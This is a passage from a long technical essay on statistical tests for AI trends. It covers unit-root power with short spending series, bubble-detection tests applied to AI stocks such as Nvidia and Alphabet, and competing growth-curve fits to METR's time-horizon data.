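Whether to allow for a break depends on whether it came from outside the process that generates the series' ordinary shocks. Perron stated that his conclusion holds only if the 1929 crash and the slowdown after 1973 are treated as exceptional events. If a crash is just a large draw from the usual shocks, the series does have permanent shocks, and putting a break there hides the evidence for them. Analysts of AI investment face the same decision about the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Treating it as a one-off shift is reasonable if such events are rare, and it allows later spending to revert to a new,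 higher level. If comparable events happen every few years, a random walk describes the series better.

An analyst who chooses the break date by looking for the sharpest bend needs a stricter threshold, because a search through many dates will find a convincing bend in most random walks.

### How much data the tests need

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects its starting assumption when that assumption is false. Suppose a yearly series truly returns to its level with φ at 0.8, a half-life of about three years, and the analyst has 30 observations. The standard error of the estimated φ is roughly

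√((1 − φ²)/T) = √(0.36/30) ≈ 0.11

The test divides the estimate of φ − 1 by its standard error, so a typical statistic is −0.2/0.11, or about −1.8. Rejecting φ = 1 requires a statistic below −2.96. The statistic has a standard deviation of about 1 across samples, so it falls below that threshold in roughly 13% of them.

The odds become even when the typical statistic equals the threshold. Solving for the number of years gives

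T ≈ c²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

where c is the threshold without its minus sign. With φ at 0.8 and c at 2.9, T is about 76, so even odds need roughly 70 to 80 years of data.

This is an approximation that ignores small-sample bias. Regressions on short series tend to estimate φ too low, which pushes the statistic down and makes rejection more likely than the formula implies. Murphy's tables, each entry of which rests on 5,000 simulated series, allow a check. With φ at 0.8 and no trend term, the Dickey–Fuller test detected reversion 36% of the time with 50 observations and 88% of the time with 100. With a trend term it managed about 23% and 69%. Interpolating between Murphy's sample sizes gives a rough figure for the years of data at which detection becomes an even bet:

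| True φ | Half-life | Approximation | Murphy, no trend term | Murphy, with trend term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 76 years | about 60 years | about 80 years |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 160 years | about 140 years | about 170 years |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 320 years | about 260 years | about 350 years |

The approximation is somewhat pessimistic for a series without a trend and about right for one with a trend. In both cases, detecting slow reversion takes centuries of data.

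Gonzalo and Lee (1996) argued that economists blame the unit-root test too much, because in their simulations ordinary t tests on mean-reverting series had similar weaknesses, and often worse ones. But even if the unit-root test is no worse than other tests, a short record is uninformative whichever statistic an analyst computes from it.

### Short AI series, and what a failure to reject means

AI records are far shorter than this. Four years of quarterly capital spending gives only 16 observations. If, as before, half of any gap disappears in about three years, the test statistic is typically about −0.7, while the threshold is about −3.1. For the test to have an even chance of detecting the return with 16 quarters, half of each shock would have to vanish within about half a quarter, which is faster than anyone expects of data-centre budgets.

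METR's early data on time horizons contained about fifteen record-setting models, released at irregular intervals, but the test assumes evenly spaced observations. Because records cannot fall, the test would also need a trend term, which lowers its power.

AI research dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so a perfect yearly record of its funding would have about 70 observations. With that many, a test would have slightly better than even odds of detecting a return to a level with a half-life of three years. If the half-life were nearer seven years, the odds would be about one in five. The actual record is patchy, and the AI winters may have been structural breaks.

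A failure to reject a unit root in such data is therefore weak evidence for one. On Murphy's figures, if a unit root and a φ of 0.8 start out equally likely, a failure to reject with 50 yearly observations raises the probability of a unit root only from 50% to 60%. With 100 observations it rises to 89%, and with 30, using the approximation above, it rises only to 52%.

A unit root alone does not show that a series compounds, because a random walk without drift also has one. Compounding requires positive average growth, which the analyst must estimate separately.

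In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Rudebusch re-examined Nelson and Plosser's evidence on the series that began the debate. He found that for many of them, the unit-root and trend-stationary models implied very different persistence, but the tests could not tell the models apart. *Unit Roots in Real GNP* went further, arguing that the models differ only in whether a shock should change one's forecast for the distant future, and that "a mere 40 years of data" can hardly contain evidence on that.

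Reporting the range of φ that the data allow is more informative. An estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.11 is compatible with a φ of 0.6, where half of a shock disappears in 16 months, and with a φ of 1, where the shock is permanent. A planner can see from this range that the data do not settle the decision.

### What helps

A longer record helps most. Lothian and Taylor used about two centuries of exchange rates and estimated half-lives of about six years for the dollar against the pound and a little under three for the franc. By the approximation above, a test needs about 145 years of data for an even chance of detecting a return with a six-year half-life, so a test on a few decades of exchange rates would probably have missed it. A longer record for AI requires a proxy, such as total business investment in computing equipment. The analyst must argue that the proxy responds to shocks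 as AI spending does, because the AI series is too short to confirm it. Longer records also contain more structural breaks.

Collecting data more often over the same years helps very little. An annual φ of 0.8 is equivalent to a quarterly φ of about 0.946. Thirty years then give 120 observations, and the standard error shrinks to 0.030, but the gap between φ and 1 shrinks to 0.054. The typical statistic is still about −1.8, and the threshold eases only from −2.96 to −2.89. Monthly data give the same answer. More generally, Perron and Shiller tabulated power for records of fixed span in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* and found that, over a wide range, power depended more on the years covered than on the number of observations. Quarterly data are still useful for dating a break or detecting shocks that fade within months.

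A panel regression pools several series, such as the capital spending of five cloud companies, and estimates one φ for all of them. Pooling five companies would cut the standard error by more than half if their shocks were unrelated, but these companies respond to the same news and often to one another. If their spending shocks have a correlation of 0.9, a simple pooled regression on all five gives about as much information as 1.2 independent companies would. The companies may also have different values of φ, and some panel tests can reject the hypothesis of no reversion when only some of the companies revert.

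Break tests are worth running when the analyst can name the event and its date without looking at the series. They fix the error Perron identified, but each added term reduces the test's power, so a test on 16 quarters with a break in the middle has almost no power. For share prices, a right-tailed version of the Dickey–Fuller test can be used to test whether φ is above 1. For technology trends, the size of each model's past forecast errors can be a better guide than a test in either tail.

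The analyst can also loosen the significance threshold. Poterba and Summers argued that when a test misses real reversion more than 80% of the time, a sensible balance between missed reversion and false alarms requires a looser threshold than the customary 5%. In the example with 30 yearly observations, moving from 5% to 10% raises the chance of detecting reversion from about 13% to about 21% and doubles the rate of false alarms.

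## Testing share prices for a bubble

The tests for reversion are designed to detect a φ below 1. A bubble in AI shares would be an explosive episode, with φ above 1, so it needs a test designed to detect that instead. A short record is less of a problem for this test, because an explosive series multiplies its distance from the starting level and can stand out clearly from ordinary shocks within a few years.

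### Reading the Dickey–Fuller test from the other end

In a study of the Nasdaq published in 2011, Phillips and colleagues ran the ordinary Dickey–Fuller regression on the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted index. They kept the starting assumption of a unit root but rejected it when the statistic was unusually high. In a long series the 5% threshold is −0.08, so even a statistic of zero is evidence of explosive growth. The threshold is below zero because of the same spurious pull towards the average that makes the ordinary test's threshold stricter.

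In the standard theory of share prices, a price has a fundamental part, the value today of all expected dividends, and may also have a bubble part, which buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price. To keep buyers willing, the bubble part has to grow at the rate of return they require, which makes it explosive. If dividends are not explosive and the required return is constant, explosive prices imply a bubble. Phillips and colleagues ran the same test on Nasdaq dividends and found no explosive behavior.

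The required return may not be constant, however. When dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, the fair price is next year's dividend divided by (r − g). Suppose g is 4% and r falls from 8% to 7%, 6% and 5% in successive years. If the dividend is held at $2 for simplicity, the fair price rises from $50 to $67, $100 and $200. These yearly gains of 33%, 50% and 100% are explosive even though there is no bubble.

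### The expanding window

A single test on a whole record can miss a bubble that has already burst, because a series that rises and then falls back looks as if it is returning to a stable level. Phillips and colleagues, for example, could not reject a unit root in the Nasdaq at the 5% level when they tested all 389 months from February 1973 to June 2005.

They therefore repeated the regression on a growing stretch of data. The first regression used the months up to April 1976, a tenth of the record, and each later one added a month until the whole record was included. The overall test uses the largest statistic from these regressions. Because the largest of several hundred statistics will often be high by chance, the test needs a higher threshold, which is 1.50 with 400 observations. The Nasdaq passed this test at the 1% level.

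To date an episode, the analyst compares each month's statistic with the threshold for a single test. The episode starts in the first month when the statistic rises above that threshold. It ends in the first later month when the statistic falls below it, provided the episode has lasted some minimum time.

By this rule, the Nasdaq became explosive in June 1995, eighteen months before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance". The statistic peaked in February 2000, and the last explosive month was July 2001. When Phillips and colleagues started the data in January 1990 instead, the explosive period still began in June 1995 but ended in October 2000.

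For the 1990s they estimated φ at 1.033 per month, with a 95% interval from 1.016 to 1.050. With data running to June 2000, the estimate was 1.04, which means that the logarithm of the bubble grew by 4% a month. They supposed that the index was 10% overvalued in June 1995 and applied this growth rate, which would have made it 173% overvalued by June 2000. The index actually peaked in March 2000, at 159% above its level at the end of 2001. The close match depends on the assumed 10%, and a different assumption would have given a very different result.

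### Letting the start of the window move

The expanding window often misses a second bubble. By the time it reaches the second boom, the regression also contains the first boom and its crash, which pull the estimated φ below 1. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, solved this by letting the start of the window move as well as the end, and published the final version as *Testing for multiple bubbles* (2015). Write DF(s, t) for the Dickey–Fuller statistic from a regression on months s to t. Then

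B(t) = the largest DF(s, t) over all possible start months s

G = the largest B(t) over all end months t

The analyst uses G to test whether the record contains an explosive episode anywhere, and B(t) to date it. The episode starts in the first month in which B(t) exceeds its threshold and ends in the first later month in which B(t) falls below it. The analyst again sets a minimum length for an episode, such as a year, which Phillips and colleagues call an inevitably arbitrary choice.

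Each window also needs a minimum length, usually a share 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the record, where T is the number of observations. With 372 months, the minimum is 38 months, so an expanding window requires 335 regressions and the flexible window requires 56,280. Searching so many windows raises the chance of a high statistic, so the threshold must be higher. The 5% threshold for G is 2.21 with 400 observations and a minimum window of a tenth of the record.

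In simulated records with two bubbles, the first lasting 20% of the record and the second 10%, the expanding window found an average of 1.05 bubbles in the records where it found any, and the flexible window found 1.83. Phillips and colleagues then applied both to the price–dividend ratio of the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. The expanding window detected two episodes and missed the subprime crisis of 2007–2008. The flexible window detected the crisis, along with the boom and crash of the 1920s, the post-war boom of 1954, the run-up to October 1987 and the dot-com years.

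The test also gave signals for the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, when prices were falling. When φ is above 1, a price that has dropped below its starting level moves away from it ever faster, so the analyst has to check whether prices were rising or falling before calling a signal a bubble.

The flexible-window test is sensitive to how many lagged changes the analyst adds to the regression to account for momentum, as in the augmented Dickey–Fuller test. Phillips and colleagues ran it on simulated random walks of 200 observations, with a threshold that should give 5% false alarms. They got 2.4% when they always used three lags, but 56% when they let significance tests pick the number of lags, up to twelve. Many of the windows are too short for so many extra terms, so they advise fixing a small number in advance.

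### What the tests find in AI shares

Most studies of AI shares concentrate on the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), in *From Innovation to Speculation*, report clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. They warn that index funds, which hold shares in proportion to company size, are less diversified than their owners may assume. *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (2025) applied the flexible window to leading American AI shares from 2014 to 2025 and found episodes of exuberance in 2020–2022 and again after 2023. These episodes tended to occur at the same time across companies and were linked to liquidity and financial stress.

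As with pooled data on capital spending, signals from companies whose share prices move together are far from independent evidence. The 2020–2022 episodes also began well before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that something other than AI contributed to them.

### Changing volatility

The usual thresholds assume that shocks have the same typical size throughout the record. But share prices alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and AI shares do so more than most. If volatility rises late in a window, a few large gains can dominate the regression and look like accelerating growth.

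*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) adapts the expanding-window test to volatility that changes over time. Sarkar and Wells simulated random walks with persistent swings in volatility and set the threshold for the start of a bubble at the 90th percentile of the simulated statistics, which is roughly ln(n)/10 for n observations. They set a separate threshold for the end because the series has by then been through an explosive phase, so a threshold derived from random walks no longer applies. A start has to persist for two months and an end for one.

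They tested twelve companies, the Magnificent Seven plus five companies that supply chips or AI software and equipment:

| Period | Companies tested | Explosive by the older test | Explosive after allowing for volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 11 | 10 | 1 (Tesla) |
| 2022–2026 | 12 | 11 | 6 (Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir) |

A test that gives a signal for nearly every company in both periods can't distinguish a boom from ordinary trading. High volatility can produce false signals. For Nvidia, the older test dated a bubble to June–November 2023, when volatility was high, while Sarkar and Wells date the main episode from November 2023, after a surprisingly strong earnings report, to September 2024. They also date episodes at TSMC from September 2025 and at Alphabet and Micron from October 2025, all three still under way when their data ended in 2026. They found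 no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026.

The two tests' different thresholds probably account for part of the gap between the columns. With 1,000 trading days, the older test requires a statistic of only about 0.02, compared with about 0.69 for the new one. Sarkar and Wells's estimates of φ are also less decisive than they look in the table. Of the twelve companies, only Micron has a 95% interval for 2022–2026 entirely above 1, and for most of the others the data remain compatible with a unit root. The method also allows only one bubble per share. Sarkar and Wells chose the later period because the run-ups occurred in it, which makes a signal more likely.

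The threshold for ending an episode is about ln(n)/2, five times the threshold for starting one, so an episode can end while the statistic is still well above the level that began it. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to about $147 in November 2024, two months after the dated episode ended. An end date therefore marks when the acceleration stopped, even if the price has not fallen.

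### When fair prices look explosive

Allowing for volatility leaves a more basic problem, which is that a new technology can make a fair price explosive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, worked this out for a technology that raises dividend growth for a time, with the boost building up, peaking and fading as adoption completes. In their model the logarithm of the fair price is

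log price = log dividend + constant + V(t)

where V(t) is the value today of the extra dividend growth still to come:

V(t) = δ(t+1) + ρ·δ(t+2) + ρ²·δ(t+3) + …

Here δ is the extra growth in each year and ρ is a discount factor, about 0.97 a year for American shares. As time passes, V changes according to

V(t) = (V(t−1) − δ(t)) / ρ

While the extra growth has not arrived, δ(t) is zero and V grows by a factor of 1/ρ, about 1.03, each year. In the same model, a bubble is also expected to grow by a factor of 1/ρ each year, so no test that uses only prices can tell the two apart.

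For example, suppose investors correctly predict that a technology will raise a company's dividends by 50% ten years from now. The price–dividend ratio jumps by about 36% at once and then climbs, slightly faster each year, until it is 50% above normal. When the dividends rise, the ratio drops back to normal. On a chart this looks like a bubble that burst, although the price did not fall and every buyer paid a fair price. Checking that current dividends are not explosive, as Phillips and colleagues did for the Nasdaq, does not prevent this mistake, because the dividends that justify the price are still in the future.

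Chen and colleagues simulated such an economy without a bubble, using values typical of post-war American shares, and ran the flexible-window test at the 5% level. The test wrongly signalled a bubble in 93% of samples when applied to log prices with a straight-line trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the price–dividend ratio. When they subtracted the true technology component, the false alarm rate fell to the intended 5%.

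These rates depend on the assumed technology. The simulated boost follows a smooth path that investors foresee, and a smaller or less predictable boost would cause fewer false alarms. In a variant where investors learn about the technology as it develops, learning raised the false-alarm rate for the price–dividend ratio from 10.4% to 29.0%, which is still far too high for a 5% test but far below 100%.

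### Taking technology out of the price

Nobody can observe the true technology component in real data, so Chen and colleagues estimated it. Over a period they assumed was free of bubbles, they fitted the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq to three measures of technology: investment in information technology, patents granted, and productivity. They then used the fitted relationship to estimate the fair price in later years, subtracted that estimate from the actual price, and tested the remainder for a bubble.

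For the dot-com years, they fitted the relationship on data from 1975–1990. Before the adjustment, the test gave signals in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After it, the only signal was from December 1999 to March 2000. The test statistic was 1.95, above the 10% threshold of 1.92 but below the 5% threshold of 2.18. The signal disappeared when they fitted on 1975–1988 or 1975–1992 instead, or left out IT investment. If the method only just detects the best-known technology bubble of recent decades, finding no signal in a later boom is weak evidence that there is no bubble.

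The test of the AI rally fitted the relationship on 2006–2019 data and found no explosive behavior in 2020–2025. The statistic was −0.28, below the 10% significance threshold of 1.81, and the result held for all 121 alternative fitting periods. One version with nine explanatory variables did pass the 10% threshold. The index was on average about 17% below its estimated fair price.

The unadjusted test on the index for 1975–2025 dated only the dot-com peak, so there was no AI signal for the adjustment to remove. This agrees with Sarkar and Wells, who used a different method. The adjustment matters more for individual companies, for which Chen and colleagues used revenue and research spending per share as the measures of fundamentals. Before adjusting, they found explosive behaviour in Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. Afterwards, only Tesla's signal remained, and a new one appeared for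 Apple. Their model explains only 41% of the variation in Apple's price over the fitting period, compared with 74% or more for five of the others, so Apple's signal may come from a poor estimate of its fair price.

### Why a missing signal does not rule out a bubble

The adjusted test assumes that a bubble does not affect the technology measures, but high share prices make it easier to raise money, and companies may spend some of that money on equipment and research. Let b be the bubble and s the share of it that the model attributes to fundamentals in this way. What remains for the test is

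adjusted price = (1 − s)·b + noise

If the technology measures absorb 60% of a bubble (s = 0.6), a bubble of 50 log points shows up as only 20. When the test still rejects after this reduction, the true bubble is at least as large as the remainder suggests, so this objection does not overturn the dot-com signal. When the test does not reject, it limits only the part of the bubble that the technology measures have not absorbed. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their AI result as a bound on the explosiveness left after the adjustment.

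The model fitted to the AI era could count bubble prices as fair value because its estimates are very sensitive to IT investment. Its coefficient on IT investment is 2.14, so a 10% rise in IT investment raises the estimated fair value of the Nasdaq by about 23%, compared with about 4% in the dot-com model, where the coefficient is 0.46. AI servers count as IT investment, so if high share prices helped to pay for a boom in data-centre building, the boom would make those same prices look fair. This feedback is possible but has not been demonstrated. Chen and colleagues found no sign that share returns predicted their technology measures, and leaving IT investment out of the model did not produce a bubble signal.

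All of these tests also look for acceleration, so they can miss a price that is far too high but no longer accelerating. They don't work for companies without a traded share price. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, consider bubble-like pricing most likely in private developers of AI models, AI application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Much of that activity is outside the stock market, whereas the large listed suppliers that the tests cover have substantial revenue and profits to support their prices.

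| Study | Shares tested | Result for the AI period |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Magnificent Seven | Exuberance in most of them |
| *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* | Leading US AI shares | Episodes in 2020–2022 and after 2023 |
| Sarkar and Wells | Twelve companies and the Nasdaq | Six companies after 2022; none in the index |
| Chen and colleagues | Magnificent Seven and the Nasdaq | Tesla and Apple after adjustment; none in the index |

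The studies disagree most about Alphabet and Nvidia, whose prices are explosive even after allowing for volatility but not after allowing for revenue and research spending. Both results can be right. The prices did accelerate, but price data alone can't show whether the companies' growth will last long enough to justify them.

### How often steep run-ups end in a crash

Another approach is to count what happened after earlier run-ups. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) identified 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. That is a base rate of about 53%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 37% to 68% because there are only 40 cases. Industries often boom together, so the cases are not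 independent and the true range is wider.

Wang and Chen note that steep run-ups predicted more crashes but not necessarily lower average returns, because industries that didn't crash often kept rising. An investor who sold after every run-up would have missed those gains. The base rate applies only to an industry that meets both conditions, so it doesn't cover the Nasdaq, which nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, or Nvidia, which rose eightfold in under two years. Nvidia is one company, and the Nasdaq is a broad index that makes up much of the market it would have to beat.

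### Checking the tests against events

The dot-com crash is the clearest success for the recursive tests, which found the Nasdaq explosive before it lost 61% between its peak in March 2000 and the end of 2001. But the signal was hard to use as a warning. The expanding window dated the start to June 1995, almost five years before the peak. The flexible window that Chen and colleagues applied to nearly the same data dated the main episode to November 1999, four months before the peak. Selling at the first date would have meant missing most of the boom, while an investor who waited for the second would have had hardly any time to sell.

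Two falls in 2026 provide a weaker check. China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen by roughly 40% by late October. Greenwood and colleagues' standard would count a fall that large as a crash, and it would add to their base rate if the index had first risen as steeply as their definition requires. None of the four studies covers Chinese shares, so this fall neither confirms nor contradicts their results.

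Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in a single day. Sarkar and Wells had dated the start of an explosive episode in the stock to October 2025, so the fall is at least in the direction expected if a bubble were bursting. But a fall like this can also come from a random walk with changing volatility, or from bad news about a fairly priced company. Under Sarkar and Wells's rule, an episode ends only if the statistic stays below its end threshold for a month, so one day's trading cannot show that the episode has ended.

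## Choosing between growth curves for AI capability

The tests for bubbles check hundreds of evenly spaced prices for acceleration. Capability data cover only a few dozen models released at irregular dates, so analysts fit whole growth curves to the data and compare them. The candidates are exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth, and the early part of an S-curve. All three can fit past results closely yet give dates years apart for when a model will manage a month-long task. Researchers have debated the choice of curve in most detail for METR's time horizon.

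### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a success curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

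Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It succeeds on 78% of 15-minute tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 12 minutes. But length accounts for only part of a task's difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

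The second step is a regression across models:

ln h = a + b·d

where d is the release date, b is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. A straight line in this equation is exponential growth in hours. Faster growth would bend the line upwards, and an S-curve would bend it down towards a ceiling. METR's line accounted for 98% of the variation in ln h. That is less decisive than it sounds, because horizons had grown from seconds to hours, and almost any smooth rising curve accounts for most of a range that wide.

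### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which yearly gains in hours begin to shrink, is 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future. The logistic curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18 (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

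They also gave a reason to expect levelling off. In a second model they treated the horizon as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the capability of the base model, and R is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and then ever more slowly. A component adds its full growth rate to the product's growth rate while it is far below its ceiling, and almost nothing once it is near that ceiling. With four equal components, the product's growth rate, measured in multiples of one component's rate, falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, unless someone invents a fifth component.

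This model, fitted to METR's data, put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the turning point for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then fell below it. Ge and colleagues left others to judge whether a breakthrough as large as reasoning would occur. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

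### Why the error score favoured the S-curve

One weakness of the comparison of 27 with 340 is that it scores errors in raw minutes, so the few longest horizons decide it. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squares, while predicting 8 minutes for a model that managed 4 adds only 16. A curve can be wrong by a factor of two or more for every model before 2024 and still score well if it passes close to the last few points.

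METR's line was fitted to logarithms, which treats a 10% miss as equally bad at every length. Scoring it in minutes penalises it for errors the fit wasn't designed to minimise, and Ge and colleagues note that the two curves aren't directly comparable for this reason. When they gave their two-technology model exponential components, its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's line, even though this version can reproduce METR's line almost exactly with γ₂ close to zero. It scored worse because it was fitted to a different objective.

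If a logistic curve and an exponential are fitted to minimise the same error, scoring them on the data used to fit them cannot show that the exponential is noticeably better. The logistic has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and with a very distant ceiling it is practically an exponential over the observed range.

### What happened after the fit

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Frontier time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, so the value at the simple S-curve's June turning point was between the two. The curve's ceiling is therefore between about 2 and 4.6 hours.

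METR published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' preprint, which did not include that model. On 20 February 2026, two weeks after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By then METR had revised its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives only about 7 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

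The simple S-curve therefore failed within weeks. The two-technology model lasted longer because it allowed for rapid growth until mid-2026, but the levelling off it projected had not appeared by November. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and that forecast period has a year left.

The 27-hour reading should not go on the same line as the earlier ones. Five hours in November 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would have become about 50 hours a year later. The gap between 50 and 27 hours probably reflects the change of tasks, so the growth rate should come only from models measured on the new set.

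### Four curves that fit equally well

An S-curve's failure to match the data does not show that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data up to GPT-5.2, fitted four curve shapes and found that they fit almost equally well.

METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI model and then fits a line through the horizons. The reanalysis did both steps at once, using a type of statistical model from educational testing. Every AI model has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four paths over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or a curve that levels off at a ceiling.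 The fit was Bayesian, so it produced a probability distribution for each path instead of a single best curve.

The scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, which the reanalysis treated as no real difference. The forecasts were far apart:

| Path of ability | 50% success on one-month tasks (95% interval) | 50% success on 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
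| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tied the 125-year threshold to fully automated coding. The intervals in this table don't include the uncertainty about which row to choose. The straight line and the quadratic reach the last threshold two and a half years apart, and the saturating curve never reaches it.

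Yet the data can hardly exclude a ceiling. When the horizon is 5 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours grows only 5% more slowly than an exponential. That would lengthen the reanalysis's estimated doubling time from 4.3 months to 4.5, which is within its 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR rejects S-curves partly because, with data only from the lower left of the curve, small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

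The data were no more informative about the other extreme, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. When the reanalysis fitted such a curve, the estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2, and that any curve except a straight line or a power law bending slightly upwards would probably fit the early years badly. The author then refitted all four curves to the merged record, and their scores were within about 3 points of one another. The merged record also has a visible kink around 2024, which no single smooth curve follows well.

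The November figures allow a rough check on the table. Going from 27 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months at the current pace. That gives a date of about September 2027, which is before the straight line's interval begins but inside the intervals for the quadratic and the power law. This is modest evidence of faster growth than the early-2026 straight line, though the tasks changed in between.

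### Uncertain human times

The reanalysis treated human completion times as exact, which its author warned made the intervals too narrow. In the comments on the post, a statistician who works with METR relayed that, for tasks with both an expert's estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement.

In late November, ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who had tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed.

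That stability doesn't help in choosing a curve, because an error shared by all tasks changes neither the slope nor any bend. Only an error that varies with task length could create or hide a bend, and METR has the fewest measured times for the longest tasks.

### Scoring curves on later models

A fairer comparison tests each curve on models released after those used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves and four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

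Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line, through a line with one break, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early part of each data series and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the series ended. A more flexible curve doesn't automatically do better on this test, because a curve that fits noise in past data tends to predict poorly. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew a sloping line between successive record-setting models, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

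On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines forecast best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed an acceleration.

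The winning pair of lines benefited from hindsight that the scoring does not remove. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had changed the pace. The method withholds future data when fitting the slopes, but whoever chose the shapes already knew about that data. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have had a second line to use. The pair is therefore better evidence about what happened in 2024 than about how well a forecaster can anticipate the next change. Several accelerating curves also scored close to the pair on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

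The cause of the bend is uncertain too. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated an acceleration of about 90% in ECI to April 2024 and one of about 40% in METR's horizon to October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, five months after the first date and a month before the second. Developers were also spending more computation on each answer and doing more reinforcement learning at the time, and these data can't separate the effects of the three changes.

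The trend for the whole field can bend upward even when no single developer has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, largely because the faster-growing company made up a rising share of the total. A record of the best model from any developer can bend in the same way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. Fitting a separate curve to each developer first helps avoid mistaking this effect for an acceleration across the field.

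All of these curves describe tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Nobody can yet fit a growth curve to this kind of work because there has been only one round of results.

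### A rule for a trend nobody understands

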